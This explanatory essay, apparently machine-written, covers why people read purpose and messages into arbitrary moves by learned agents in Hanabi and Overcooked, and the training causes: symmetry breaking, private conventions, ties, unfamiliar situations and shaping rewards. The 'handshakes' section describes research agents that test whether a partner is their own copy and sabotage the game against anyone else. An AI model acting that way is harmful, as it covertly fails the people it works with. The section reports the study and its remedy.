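# How people read intention and signals into the arbitrary behavior of learned agents

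## What does it mean to read a signal into an agent's arbitrary move?

People who share a task with a computer program tend to assume that its moves have a purpose, and sometimes that a move is a message for them. They are often right, but some moves come from a quirk of training or an arbitrary choice between two equally good options, and these can look just as deliberate. Over-reading means seeing more meaning in a move than the program's way of choosing it can support. Much of the evidence comes from two cooperative games, the card game Hanabi and the kitchen game Overcooked. In both, the partners share one score, so a wrong guess about the other player hurts them both.

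Hanabi players see their partner's cards but not their own, so each depends on the other's hints. In *An Intentional AI for Hanabi*, Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba (2017) describe a person who holds four red cards, none of which the pair can use yet. The partner, a program, points out all the red cards. This hint is very informative. Before any hints, each of the five cards in a hand could be any of 25 combinations of colour and rank, for a total of 125 possibilities. Pointing out the four red cards removes 20 possibilities from each of them and 5 from the remaining card, 85 in total. Naming the colour of the remaining card instead would remove only 40.

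The person does not count possibilities. The person wonders why the partner brought up red at this moment, thinks about the order in which the cards arrived, and concludes that one of them must be ready to play. Any red card the person now plays will fail. (Eger and colleagues offer the case as an illustration of a likely inference. The failure follows from the set-up, and they do not report it as a game that somebody played.)

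Outer, the program in this example, is an untrained, rule-based agent modelled on earlier work by Osawa. It plays a card only when its information shows that the card fits, so the red hint would be helpful and harmless to a partner like itself. Eger and colleagues also wrote two rule-based agents, Intentional and Full, that choose hints to prompt a particular action from the partner. Given the same four cards, Intentional predicts that a red hint would lead the person to play a red card. No red card should be played, so Intentional doesn't give the hint. People scored higher with Intentional than with Outer.

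### The two games

The Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colours, ranked 1 to 5, and the players try to build one stack per colour in ascending order. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outward, so only the partner can see them. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint by naming a colour or a rank and pointing to every matching card in the partner's hand. A hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and a discard restores one. If a played card does not fit its stack, the pair loses one of three lives, and losing the third ends the game. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, 25 at most. The official rules give zero to a pair that runs out of lives, though many researchers count the cards anyway. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) calculates that players can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to spell out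 the colour and rank of all 25 cards they need. Good players therefore have to infer more from a hint than its literal content.

The research version of Overcooked comes from Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks on a small grid put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter, which earns the pair 20 points. Each cook can step in four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them. The participant instructions in *CooT* (2025) add that two cooks cannot occupy the same location, so they can get in each other's way. Overcooked has no hints. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, and each learns about the other's plans only by watching the other move.

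### Learned agents and conventions

Outer follows rules that a person wrote, whereas a learned agent gets its behaviour from training. This is usually reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and comes to favour the actions that brought higher rewards. Training produces a policy, which maps what the agent observes to the probabilities of its actions. In self-play, researchers train or test an agent with copies of itself. In cross-play, they test it with partners it did not train with, often agents from separate runs of the same training method.

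Partners who play together for long enough develop conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) follows the philosopher David Lewis in defining these as regularities that give an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the simple example of a hint of "green", which establishes that a card is green. If both players also know that they only name the colour of playable cards, the hint means "playable" as well. Human players have many such habits, and *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (Canaan, Gao and colleagues, 2020) mentions the habit of discarding unidentified cards from oldest to newest.

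Conventions are "up to us" rather than settled by nature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It is less clear whether they need a group. In *Convention for One Thought*, O'Connor (2026) argues that a single individual can have conventions that coordinate past and future selves. Self-play seems closely related, since one policy plays both sides.

A person who plays with an agent forms a mental model of what it wants, knows and will do. They over-read it when that model includes things the agent's policy does not contain.

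### Five things a puzzling move can be

Some puzzling moves really are signals. A signal is an action that a player chooses, or that training selected, because of what the partner will infer from it. A cue also gives an observer information, but it was not chosen or selected for that effect. Biologists make a similar distinction. Maynard Smith and Harper define a signal as something that evolved because of its effect on the receiver. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that learning, like genetic evolution, can select signals, so the definition can include signals that come from training.

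The finesse, a favourite of experienced Hanabi players, is a signal that relies on a shared convention and looks like a blunder. In an example from Bard and colleagues, Ann tells Carl that one of his cards is a 2. It is the red 2, which can't be played yet, but Carl will probably take it for the white 2, which can, and play it. Bob, whose turn comes between theirs, sees the mistake coming and asks himself why Ann would invite it. The only sensible explanation is that Bob holds the red 1, probably as his newest card, and should play it now. Carl can then play the red 2, so one hint token leads to two plays. Two-player games have a related move, in which a hint about one card leads the partner to play a different one. In public logs from hanab.live, a site whose community teaches its conventions, Fukushima and Puphal found that about 4 percent of people's plays came right after a hint to a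 different card. The figure was about half a percent for learned agents at the most interpretive level of Off-Belief Learning, a training method that adds interpretation of past moves step by step.

A hint can also follow a convention that arose between training partners and that outsiders do not share. Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained Hanabi agents in self-play and found that a hint of red or yellow meant the partner's newest card was playable, whatever its colour. The partner played that card next more than 80 percent of the time. A person given a red hint would look at their red cards instead. Other learned agents can misread such hints too. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe an agent that hints a certain colour to get its partner to discard their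 first card, and a separately trained partner that responds to the same hint by playing its second card. Agents trained by that method averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 when paired with separately trained agents.

Overcooked offers many cues because cooks have to walk to what they need. If a soup is ready and a cook is close to the dish dispenser, the cook is probably about to fetch a dish. Carroll and colleagues use this example with a person as the cook, and it works the same way with an agent. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) introduces a variant that can hide information from one of the players, which makes cues and signals harder to tell apart. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a layout in which only one agent sees the recipe, and the other has to infer it from the ingredients its partner carries and puts in the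 pot. An agent that fetches an ingredient because the soup needs it leaves a cue. If training also favoured fetching it early, because partners then guessed the recipe sooner, the same action would be a signal. An onlooker could not tell which it was from seeing the action once.

Some arbitrary moves break ties between equally good options. One of the kitchens in Carroll and colleagues' study is a ring, and two cooks who circulate in it need to agree on a direction. For a given part of the task, the self-play agents usually played as if traffic would move only clockwise or only counterclockwise. People had no such preference, and they kept colliding with the agents until the people gave way. Either direction would have worked for a pair that kept to it, so the agent's fixed direction did not reflect a judgment about the soup or the person. The rule-based agent Full breaks ties more simply.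 When several of its cards qualify for the same action, it takes the leftmost, and the card's position has no further meaning.

The last possibility is that the policy has broken down. Gessler and colleagues tested the learned agents from Carroll and colleagues' public demonstration in the simplest kitchen and found that leaving plates on several counters was enough to make them fail. The agents stood in corners or repeatedly put an onion on a counter and picked it up again, although they were still able to do every step of making the next soup. A person could easily mistake the agent's handling of the onion for a request to clear the counters. Gessler and colleagues attribute the failure to training that covered too few of the situations an unfamiliar partner can create.

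### What "arbitrary" means

A move is arbitrary here if another would have served the agent's training objective equally well. For a convention, this test applies to how the agents play together. If two agents would do equally well by both moving clockwise or both moving counterclockwise, the choice between those two patterns is arbitrary. Once they have settled on clockwise, a single counterclockwise step causes a collision, so the direction of each step is no longer arbitrary.

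Hu and colleagues' 2020 paper gives this a precise form. Write $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ for the expected score of two partners with policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and let $\phi$ be a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping red and blue throughout Hanabi. Then

$$J(\pi_1, \pi_2) = J(\phi(\pi_1), \phi(\pi_2)).$$

A pair that uses red for "play your newest card" scores the same as a pair that uses blue. But if the colours are relabelled for only one partner, the score $J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))$ can collapse. Some arbitrary conventions don't depend on which colour is used. Even after Hu and colleagues changed the training to remove any advantage from picking out particular colours, one of their agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

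So a private convention is informative even though its form is arbitrary. Foerster and colleagues estimated that their agents got roughly 40 percent of their information about hidden cards through conventions, and the rest from the literal content of hints and from counting cards. Someone who suspects a hidden message in such an agent's red hint is right, but decodes it incorrectly. The agent that keeps picking up an onion and putting it back on the counter, however, isn't sending a message.

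Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, recall two terms from Lowe and colleagues' work on communication between agents. Positive signalling means that a sender's messages depend on what the sender observes or does. Positive listening means that messages change what the receiver does. A person who clears the counters because of the onion shows positive listening, even though the onion wasn't a signal.

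The word "arbitrary" doesn't quite fit Outer, because Outer has no training objective. Its red hint followed from its rules and was a good hint for a partner of the same kind. But as with the learned agents, the reason for the move differs from what a person takes it to mean.

### Purpose, strategy and communication

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people play Hanabi with rule-based and learned agents and rate statements such as "I understand the bot's intentions". A player who agrees with that statement might think that the agent wants some result (purpose), that a move is part of a plan (strategy), or that the agent is telling the player something (communication). People shift between these interpretations without noticing, and they can be wrong about any one of them while being right about the other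 two.

An observer can be right about an agent's goal and still mistake its movement for communication. In the smallest Overcooked kitchen, Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents always carried a finished soup to the counter by the same route, even when a person stood in the way. An observer who thinks the agent is trying to deliver the soup is right. It is also fair to say the agent has a plan, since its steps belong to a fixed delivery sequence. But an agent that walks into somebody on this route is not asking that person to move. A player who believes it is, and steps aside, still gets the soup delivered and so has no reason to give up the belief.

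People can read too much strategy into the hints of the rule-based agent Intentional. Each hint is meant to tell the partner what to do. To choose one, Intentional predicts how the person would treat each card after the hint, rejects any hint that would get the wrong card played or discarded, and scores the rest, with 3 points for each card the person should play, 2 for a useless card to discard and 1 for a card the pair can spare. It calculates nothing beyond this, so a player who takes the hint as the start of a plan spanning several turns is mistaken. People also make the opposite mistake of seeing no purpose in a move that has one. Siu and colleagues recall Move 37 in AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake at first and which observers later credited with winning the game.

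Of the three, purpose is the hardest to misread while reading the other two correctly, but this can happen with Foerster and colleagues' learned agents. The agents sometimes tried to play an unplayable card to convey information to their partner. An onlooker could correctly see a plan and a message in that move but wrongly assume that the agent wanted the card on the stack.

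## Where do a learned agent's odd moves come from?

A learned agent can develop a habit that nobody designed and that its training objective did not require. Training favours an action that has been rewarded, even when another would have been rewarded just as well, so an early accident can become permanent. Only some of the resulting moves carry information for a partner.

### Nine equal levers

Hu and colleagues opened their 2020 paper with a small example. Two players who can't talk to each other each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they earn 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they get nothing. The nine 1-point levers have no labels, so the players can't agree in advance on "the one on the left".

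In self-play, a lever is worth its payoff times the probability that the partner pulls it too. Suppose a policy starts by pulling every lever with probability 0.1. Each of the nine levers that pay a full point is then worth 0.1, and the tenth, which pays 0.9, is worth 0.09. Suppose a few lucky matches raise the probability of the fourth lever to 0.12, and the others drop to about 0.098. The fourth lever is now worth 0.12, compared with 0.098 for the other full-paying levers and 0.088 for the tenth, so training raises its probability again. The partner is a copy of the policy and changes in the same way. This continues until both always pull the fourth lever.

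In another training run, the same process might settle on the seventh lever. Two agents from separate runs match with probability 1/9, so their expected reward is about 0.11. They could have earned 0.9 every time by pulling the tenth lever, but self-play doesn't favor it because two copies of the same agent can earn a full point with another lever. Hu and colleagues trained agents with 30 random seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices). The self-play agents earned the full point with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

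An agent that pulls the fourth lever again and again settled on it through early luck, though someone watching may wonder what is special about that lever. The same kind of luck can be dangerous outside a toy game. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, imagine robots that avoid each other by swerving left or right. The robots in each training run learn one side at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time.

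### Training against relabelled partners

Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed, changes the partner during training. The partner still uses the agent's own policy, but with the interchangeable parts of the game relabelled at random. If $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, Other-Play looks for the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)),$$

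where $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' parts of the policy. In the lever game, a relabelled partner that wants the fourth lever may pull any of the nine, so the fourth lever is worth only 1/9. The tenth lever has no twin. Relabelling leaves it where it is, and it is still worth 0.9. Other-Play agents all learned to pull it, and they kept matching when they met agents from other runs.

The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable and can be rearranged in 120 ways. When an agent hints red during training, its partner may receive the hint as blue. A convention such as "red means play your newest card" stops working, because the partner can't recover which colour the agent hinted.

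But the agents can still give every colour the same meaning. One of Hu and colleagues' agents did this, using any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", and it was the worst partner for the best agent in its group. Ranks are not interchangeable, since a 1 has to be played before a 2. *Off-Belief Learning* reports that Other-Play agents consistently settled on conventions in which rank hints tell the partner to play a card.

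Treutlein and colleagues use another lever game to show that completing the list of relabellings would not solve the problem. The game has two levers and two rounds. Players gain 1 point for a match and lose 1 for a mismatch, and they see each other's choice after the first round. They can only guess in the first round, so they match half the time. If they match, they can match again either by both repeating their choice or by both switching to the other lever. If they don't match, they guess again.

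Both plans, repeating and switching, are worth half a point on average, and Other-Play rates them equally. But if one player repeats and the other switches, every success in the first round leads to a failure in the second, and the average falls to minus half a point. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, Other-Play learned both plans equally well, so agents from different runs often had incompatible plans.

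They proved that giving all the designers the same rule for choosing between equally good plans solves the formal version of the problem, but argued that this solution is unsatisfying because the shared rule can itself be arbitrary. Designers who can agree on an arbitrary rule have already done some of the coordinating that their agents were supposed to do without help. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* raises a different objection, that agents may have no signal left to coordinate on once Other-Play has removed the arbitrary conventions.

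### Private conventions

An agent's accidental habit becomes a private convention when its partner learns to infer something from it. Suppose a Hanabi agent happens to hint red slightly more often when its partner's newest card is playable. A partner that responds by playing that card will do slightly better, which makes the red hint more useful. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu et al.) describes self-play conventions as the result of each agent adapting to its partner's random biases.

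They show the result in a guessing game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a light bulb at no loss of points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. Either player can also quit for a small reward. The self-play agents all learned to use the bulb, but "on" meant cat in some runs and dog in others, so pairs from different runs scored 10 about half the time and minus 10 the rest. Removing the barrier would have earned 5 points with any partner who could tell a cat from a dog. The bulb is a real signal between agents trained together, but a stranger who trusts it earns about zero on average, less than the half point Bob gets for quitting.

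People can invent conventions like these too. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) points out that Hanabi players who plan together could let an arbitrary colour stand for an arbitrary position in the hand. Unlike learned agents, these players would know they had agreed on the convention.

The effect on Hanabi scores was large for early learned agents. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collects the two-player results published up to then. Agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a self-play method, averaged 24.0 with copies of themselves and 3.0 in cross-play. The best Other-Play agents averaged 24.1 with copies of themselves, 22.5 in cross-play and 15.8 with people.

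It would be a mistake to credit relabelling with the whole improvement. Both cross-play figures leave out the worst agent in each group, which makes little difference. More importantly, the best Other-Play agents had also practised predicting whether each of their cards was playable, safe to discard or unknown. Hu and colleagues' 2020 paper tested the two changes separately, with twelve agents for each method. The prediction task alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone:

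| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play, all agents |
|---|---:|---:|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The score with people comes from a small test in the same paper. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, without being told anything about either. They averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Unlike some self-play agents, this one played well with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, averaging 20.99 with them. An agent can therefore play well with similarly trained agents and still be a difficult partner for people.

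These results are several years old, but ordinary self-play can still produce the same problem. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) trained Hanabi agents with independent PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The agents averaged 24.04 points when paired with copies of themselves and 4.02 in cross-play. The median cross-play score was only 0.12, so a minority of high scores raised the average. Adding Other-Play increased the cross-play average to just 8.61. It rose to 21.64 when the agents also learned to expect partners whose strategies differed by more than a swap of colours but scored about as well.

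Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether differences in code add to the disagreement between agents trained with different seeds. They trained Other-Play agents for the cooperative game Yokai with 22 versions of the code and kept the 11 versions that produced competent players. Agents from different versions scored an average of 4.85 together, and agents from the same version but different seeds averaged 4.89, so the code changes added no measurable disagreement. The scores also fell into clusters, as they would if each run settled on one of a few conventions.

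Incompatible habits can also arise without reinforcement learning. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes language models that work out policies for a game called Brittle Bridge. GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast came up with incompatible conventions for assigning roles to the two players. In its reasoning, GPT 5.2 described its convention as widely compatible.

But self-play does not always lead to private conventions. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) compares driving agents from five separate self-play runs. The agents did about as well with partners from other runs as with partners from their own. Perhaps roads and lanes already settle many of the choices that the lever game leaves open.

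### Handshakes

Some learned agents do make moves that test who their partner is. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) call these moves handshakes in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*. To train a varied collection of agents, they rewarded each new agent for scoring well with a copy of itself and badly with the agents they already had. They hoped this would produce new strategies, but an agent can also meet both goals by recognizing its partner and cooperating only with its copy.

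In the Overcooked illustration, a cook begins by putting a plate in a strange place. A copy of this cook would pick the plate up, while any other partner would carry on fetching onions. If the plate is still there a moment later, the first cook sabotages the game, for example by doing nothing until the end. A person who ignored the plate would therefore fail the test without knowing about it. Adding the test barely reduces performance in self-play, because a strong self-play policy can behave in many different ways in situations that rarely come up.

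The measurements come from a simpler game, Balance Beam. Two agents stand on a line of five positions, and both must move every turn. They score highly when they land on the same position, and an agent that steps off the line ends the game with a large penalty. After the new agent was trained to do badly with an earlier agent, 16 percent of their games together ended with a step off the line. The new agent scored 1.6 out of a possible 2 with a copy of itself, and Sarkar and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the handshake.

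The remedy was to begin some practice games with a mixture of moves from games with copies and games with other agents. At a random moment, the game switched to ordinary self-play without notice. An unfamiliar opening no longer meant the partner was a stranger, so the agent could now lose points by sabotaging the game. With the best setting, the agent scored a perfect 2 with its copy and never stepped off the line.

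Handshakes of this kind come from an unusual training objective that rewards an agent for failing with unfamiliar partners. Ordinary self-play has no such reward, so a standard Overcooked agent that leaves a plate in an odd place is probably not testing its partner.

### Ties between actions

When two actions are equally good, the agent still has to do one of them. Imagine an Overcooked cook who is standing by the pot with a dish while the soup finishes cooking. The cook can stand still, or can step left and get back in time. A step to the right would block the partner and cost the pair about a point. Two training runs might produce the following estimates of the points still to come (the numbers are invented):

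| Action | True value | Estimate in run A | Estimate in run B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stand still | 10.00 | 10.02 | 9.98 |
| Step left | 10.00 | 9.99 | 10.01 |
| Step right | 9.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 |

The small errors come from the network's random starting values and from chance events in the practice games. If the finished agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, an error of 0.03 points is enough to make the cook from run A always stand still and the cook from run B always step left. A partner might decide that the first cook is patient and the second restless, or that the step left is an invitation to come closer.

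Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, note that two actions will almost never have exactly the same probability after training, so an agent that always takes the most likely one nearly always behaves in a fixed way. When the probabilities are close, people can easily mistake this consistency for a strong preference.

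The agent can also choose at random and favour the actions with higher estimates. A common formula gives action $a$ the probability

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\exp(Q(a)/\alpha)}{\sum_{b} \exp(Q(b)/\alpha)},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the estimated value and $\alpha$ controls how random the choice is. With $\alpha = 1$, the cook from run A stands still 43 percent of the time, steps left 42 percent of the time and steps right 15 percent of the time. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the first two figures become 57 and 43 percent, and the step to the right practically disappears. The same estimates can therefore produce a statue or a fidget.

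Swapping partners between pairs of agents shows whether a difference in their habits matters. Sarkar and colleagues describe two pairs of Overcooked agents that divide the work in the same way but walk different routes. If the pairs swap partners and still score as well, the difference in routes doesn't matter to the task. In a game where partners must choose the same lever, pairs that had settled on different levers would fail this test immediately.

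### Situations that training did not cover

The Overcooked agents kept picking up and putting down an onion for a different reason. They had little or no experience of a kitchen with plates on several counters. A trained network still produces an action in an unfamiliar situation, but no reward has corrected that action.

An agent that chooses its action only from what it currently sees can get stuck in a loop. Suppose its most likely action is to pick up an onion when its hands are empty and the onion is on the counter, but to put the onion down again when it is holding it and the plates are still scattered over the counters. Each action recreates the situation that leads to the other, so the agent will continue until something else in the kitchen changes.

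Gessler and colleagues designed the Button Game to separate this kind of failure from a clash of conventions. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights up a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, Bob can identify the animal by whether the bulb's number is odd or even, so the players don't need to agree on a convention. Self-play agents still failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs that his own Alice tended to light. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got every answer right with every partner.

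They then tried a similar cure in Overcooked. They let separately trained agents play together, saved every tenth situation that came up, and used these situations as starting points for more self-play. They repeated this ten times during training. No agent ever trained with another run's agent, so the agents had no chance to develop a shared convention. They only became familiar with more kitchens. The scores for the three layouts where cross-play had been a problem were as follows:

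| Layout | Ordinary training: self-play / cross-play | With added situations: self-play / cross-play |
|---|---:|---:|
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of situations explains most of the trouble in Overcooked. This is convincing for Forced Coordination, where the gap between self-play and cross-play shrank from 61 points to 8. The case is weaker for Coordination Ring, where cross-play scores doubled but self-play scores also rose, so the gap fell only from 118 points to 71. The two cooks in the ring also have to agree on a direction, so clashing conventions could account for some of the remaining gap.

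### Random exploration and extra rewards

An agent has to try unfamiliar actions during training to find out whether they are better. If the finished agent still chooses partly at random, it will continue to make some of these exploratory moves. The cook's occasional step to the right, for example, has no purpose, and the agent may do something else the next time it is in the same position.

Randomness during training can also prevent arbitrary habits. Forkel and colleagues describe a game in which two players each choose one of three actions. They earn 2 points if both choose the first or both choose the second, lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and earn 1 if either chooses the third. Ordinary self-play ends with both players choosing the first action or both choosing the second, depending on where training started. In a large mixed population, these agents average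 zero, although they could each have earned 1 point by choosing the third action.

Forkel and colleagues gave agents a bonus during training for keeping their choice of actions random. They proved, for an idealized form of training, that a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, which treats interchangeable options alike. In the three-action game, the agents stopped splitting into incompatible groups once the bonus was large enough. A larger bonus than usual also gave standard Hanabi agents nearly perfect cross-play with one another. In Yokai, however, a bonus large enough to make all the runs agree produced very poor players.

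Designers sometimes add temporary "shaping rewards" to steer an agent toward useful behaviour early in training. The habits this creates can last after the rewards end. For *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu and colleagues gave an agent extra points for colour hints early in training to produce a partner unlike the usual Other-Play agents, which use rank conventions. This agent, Color Bot, communicated mainly through colour. Other-Play agents averaged 22.81 points with an agent that used rank conventions and 4.05 with Color Bot. A partner who noticed Color Bot's preference for colour hints would not be able to tell that it came from an early training bonus.

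### What a partner can learn from each kind of move

A single move can have more than one of these causes. For example, the form of Color Bot's hints comes from an extra reward, and their meaning comes from a convention.

| Source of the move | Example | Does the move carry information? | For whom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken symmetry | Always pulling the fourth lever | It helps to predict the agent's next choice, but says nothing about the lever's merits | Anyone who has seen the habit before |
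| Private convention | A colour hint that means "play your fifth card" | Yes | Training partners, and anyone who has learned the convention |
| Handshake | A plate left in a strange place | Yes, the partner's response shows whether it is a copy | Copies of the agent, and the agent itself |
| Tie between actions | Stepping left while the soup cooks | Nothing about which action is better | Nobody, though an observer can learn to expect the habit |
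| Unfamiliar situation | Picking up and putting down the same onion | It is a cue that the agent is stuck, not a request | Someone who knows how the agent normally plays |
| Random exploration | An occasional step into the partner's way | No | Nobody |
| Shaping reward | A lasting preference for colour hints | Only if the partners have built a convention on it | Partners who share that convention |

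## Why do people take such moves as purposeful, and as meant for them?

A person playing with a learned agent doesn't see the training behind its habits. They see a cook put an onion down and pick it up again, and they explain this as if a person had done it. This way of explaining behaviour works well among people, and psychologists have described it in enough detail to show where it can go wrong with an agent. But their evidence comes from cartoons, videos of people, gadgets and robots rather than agents trained to play a game, so applying their results to Hanabi and Overcooked is an inference.

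### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called one common way of predicting behaviour the "intentional stance". You treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and then expect it to do whatever serves those wants. Waytz (2013), in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, quotes this method in a chapter on why people see minds in animals and machines. An Overcooked player uses it when they expect the other cook to fetch a dish because the soup is nearly ready.

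Dennett contrasted the intentional stance with the physical stance, in which people predict behaviour from physics, and the design stance, in which they predict it from what something was built to do. They take the design stance when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing its circuits. Neither of these two stances is much use to somebody playing with a learned agent. The player can't predict its behaviour from the numbers in its neural network, and nobody designed its habit of carrying soup by the same route, so the player is left with the intentional stance.

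People very readily see purpose in behavior. In 1944 the psychologists Heider and Simmel showed people a film of geometric shapes moving around a screen. According to Waytz, all but one of the participants described a human drama in which the shapes had motives and feelings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) recounts one evolutionary explanation, that mistaking a wind-blown bush for a predator was far less dangerous for our ancestors than mistaking a predator for a bush. The imbalance is smaller in Hanabi, where acting on an imagined message can lose a life.

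When people attribute goals to a robot or another non-human agent, they also assume that it is rational, predictable and consistent, according to *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds*. But a learned agent can be perfectly consistent without having a reason, like the cook that always steps left while the soup finishes.

### Working backwards from an action to a goal

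Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the intentional stance into a calculation. Planning goes from a goal to the actions that would achieve it efficiently. An observer has to go the other way:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}, \text{environment}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}, \text{environment})\; P(\text{goal} \mid \text{environment}).$$

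A goal is more believable if it was plausible to begin with and if someone who had it would probably have acted this way. The model allows for imperfect planning through a parameter $\beta$. The higher $\beta$ is, the more reliably the agent picks the best action.

How much an observer infers from a move depends heavily on $\beta$. Suppose a cook can reach the dish dispenser by a direct route or by one that is two steps longer (the numbers are invented). Under the model, a cook who wants a dish takes the longer route with probability $1/(1+e^{2\beta})$, which is about 2 percent for $\beta = 2$ and 27 percent for $\beta = 0.5$. An observer who thinks the cook is precise will conclude from the detour that the cook wants something else, while one who thinks the cook is clumsy will conclude very little.

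To test the model, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a small maze with three possible destinations, A, B and C. They paused each animation partway and asked how likely each destination was. The ratings fit an expectation that the dot would move efficiently. When the dot went around a solid wall, people thought it might be heading for either A or B. When the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B and the dot still went around, people rated B as less likely, since a dot heading there would be expected to use the gap.

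In the model that best matched these ratings, the dot could change its goal along the way. Baker and colleagues also considered models in which the agent had a single fixed goal or stopped at a subgoal first. In every model the agent has some goal. The experimenters had also told participants that the dots had goals, introducing them as intelligent aliens, each heading somewhere.

Such a model can treat an aimless step only as noise, through $\beta$. This works badly for learned agents. A cook trained by self-play may work almost flawlessly for a minute, which gives an observer good reason to think it precise. Then somebody leaves plates on the counters and the cook gets stuck with its onion. If the observer keeps the old estimate of $\beta$, noise no longer explains the cook's behavior, and a hidden purpose looks like the better explanation.

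### Expecting a hint to be relevant

People reason differently about Hanabi hints, because they already know that a hint is communication and have to work out how much it communicates. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that listeners expect speakers to be cooperative and relevant, and use this expectation to infer what a speaker left unsaid. If a driver says "I'm out of petrol" and a passer-by answers "There's a garage round the corner", the driver concludes that the garage is open and sells petrol, though the passer-by said neither.

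The rational speech act model puts this in terms of probabilities. It starts with a literal listener, who hears an utterance $u$ and considers every meaning $m$ for which it is true. Let $T(u,m)$ be 1 if the utterance is true of that meaning and 0 otherwise. The speaker prefers utterances that would lead the literal listener to the right meaning, less any cost $C(u)$ of producing them. A pragmatic listener then works backwards from the speaker's choice:

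$$L_0(m \mid u) \propto T(u,m)\,P(m)$$

$$S(u \mid m) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,(\log L_0(m \mid u) - C(u))\big)$$

$$L(m \mid u) \propto S(u \mid m)\,P(m)$$

The last line applies inverse planning to utterances instead of steps through a maze. The parameter $\alpha$ plays the same role as $\beta$, so a higher value means the speaker chooses more carefully.

In a small example using Hanabi cards, a red 1, a red 2 and a blue 1 lie face up on a table. The speaker wants the listener to pick one of them and may name one colour or one rank. The speaker says "red". Taken literally, this leaves the red 1 and the red 2 equally likely. But a speaker who wanted the red 2 could have said "two", which fits no other card, whereas "red" and "one", the only words that fit the red 1, each fit two cards. With $\alpha = 1$ and no costs, the speaker says "red" half the time when they want the red 1 and a third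 of the time when they want the red 2. The listener should therefore give the red 1 a probability of 0.6. If the speaker chooses more carefully, with $\alpha = 4$, that rises to 0.89.

If the speaker picks a true word at random, the probability goes back to 0.5. So everything the listener gained beyond the literal content came from assuming that the speaker had weighed the alternatives with the listener in mind. The person with four red cards wrongly assumed this about the rule-based agent Outer, though the reasoning would have been good with a thoughtful human partner. With a learned agent, the assumption can fail in another way, because the agent may have adapted its hints to a listener who interprets them quite differently.

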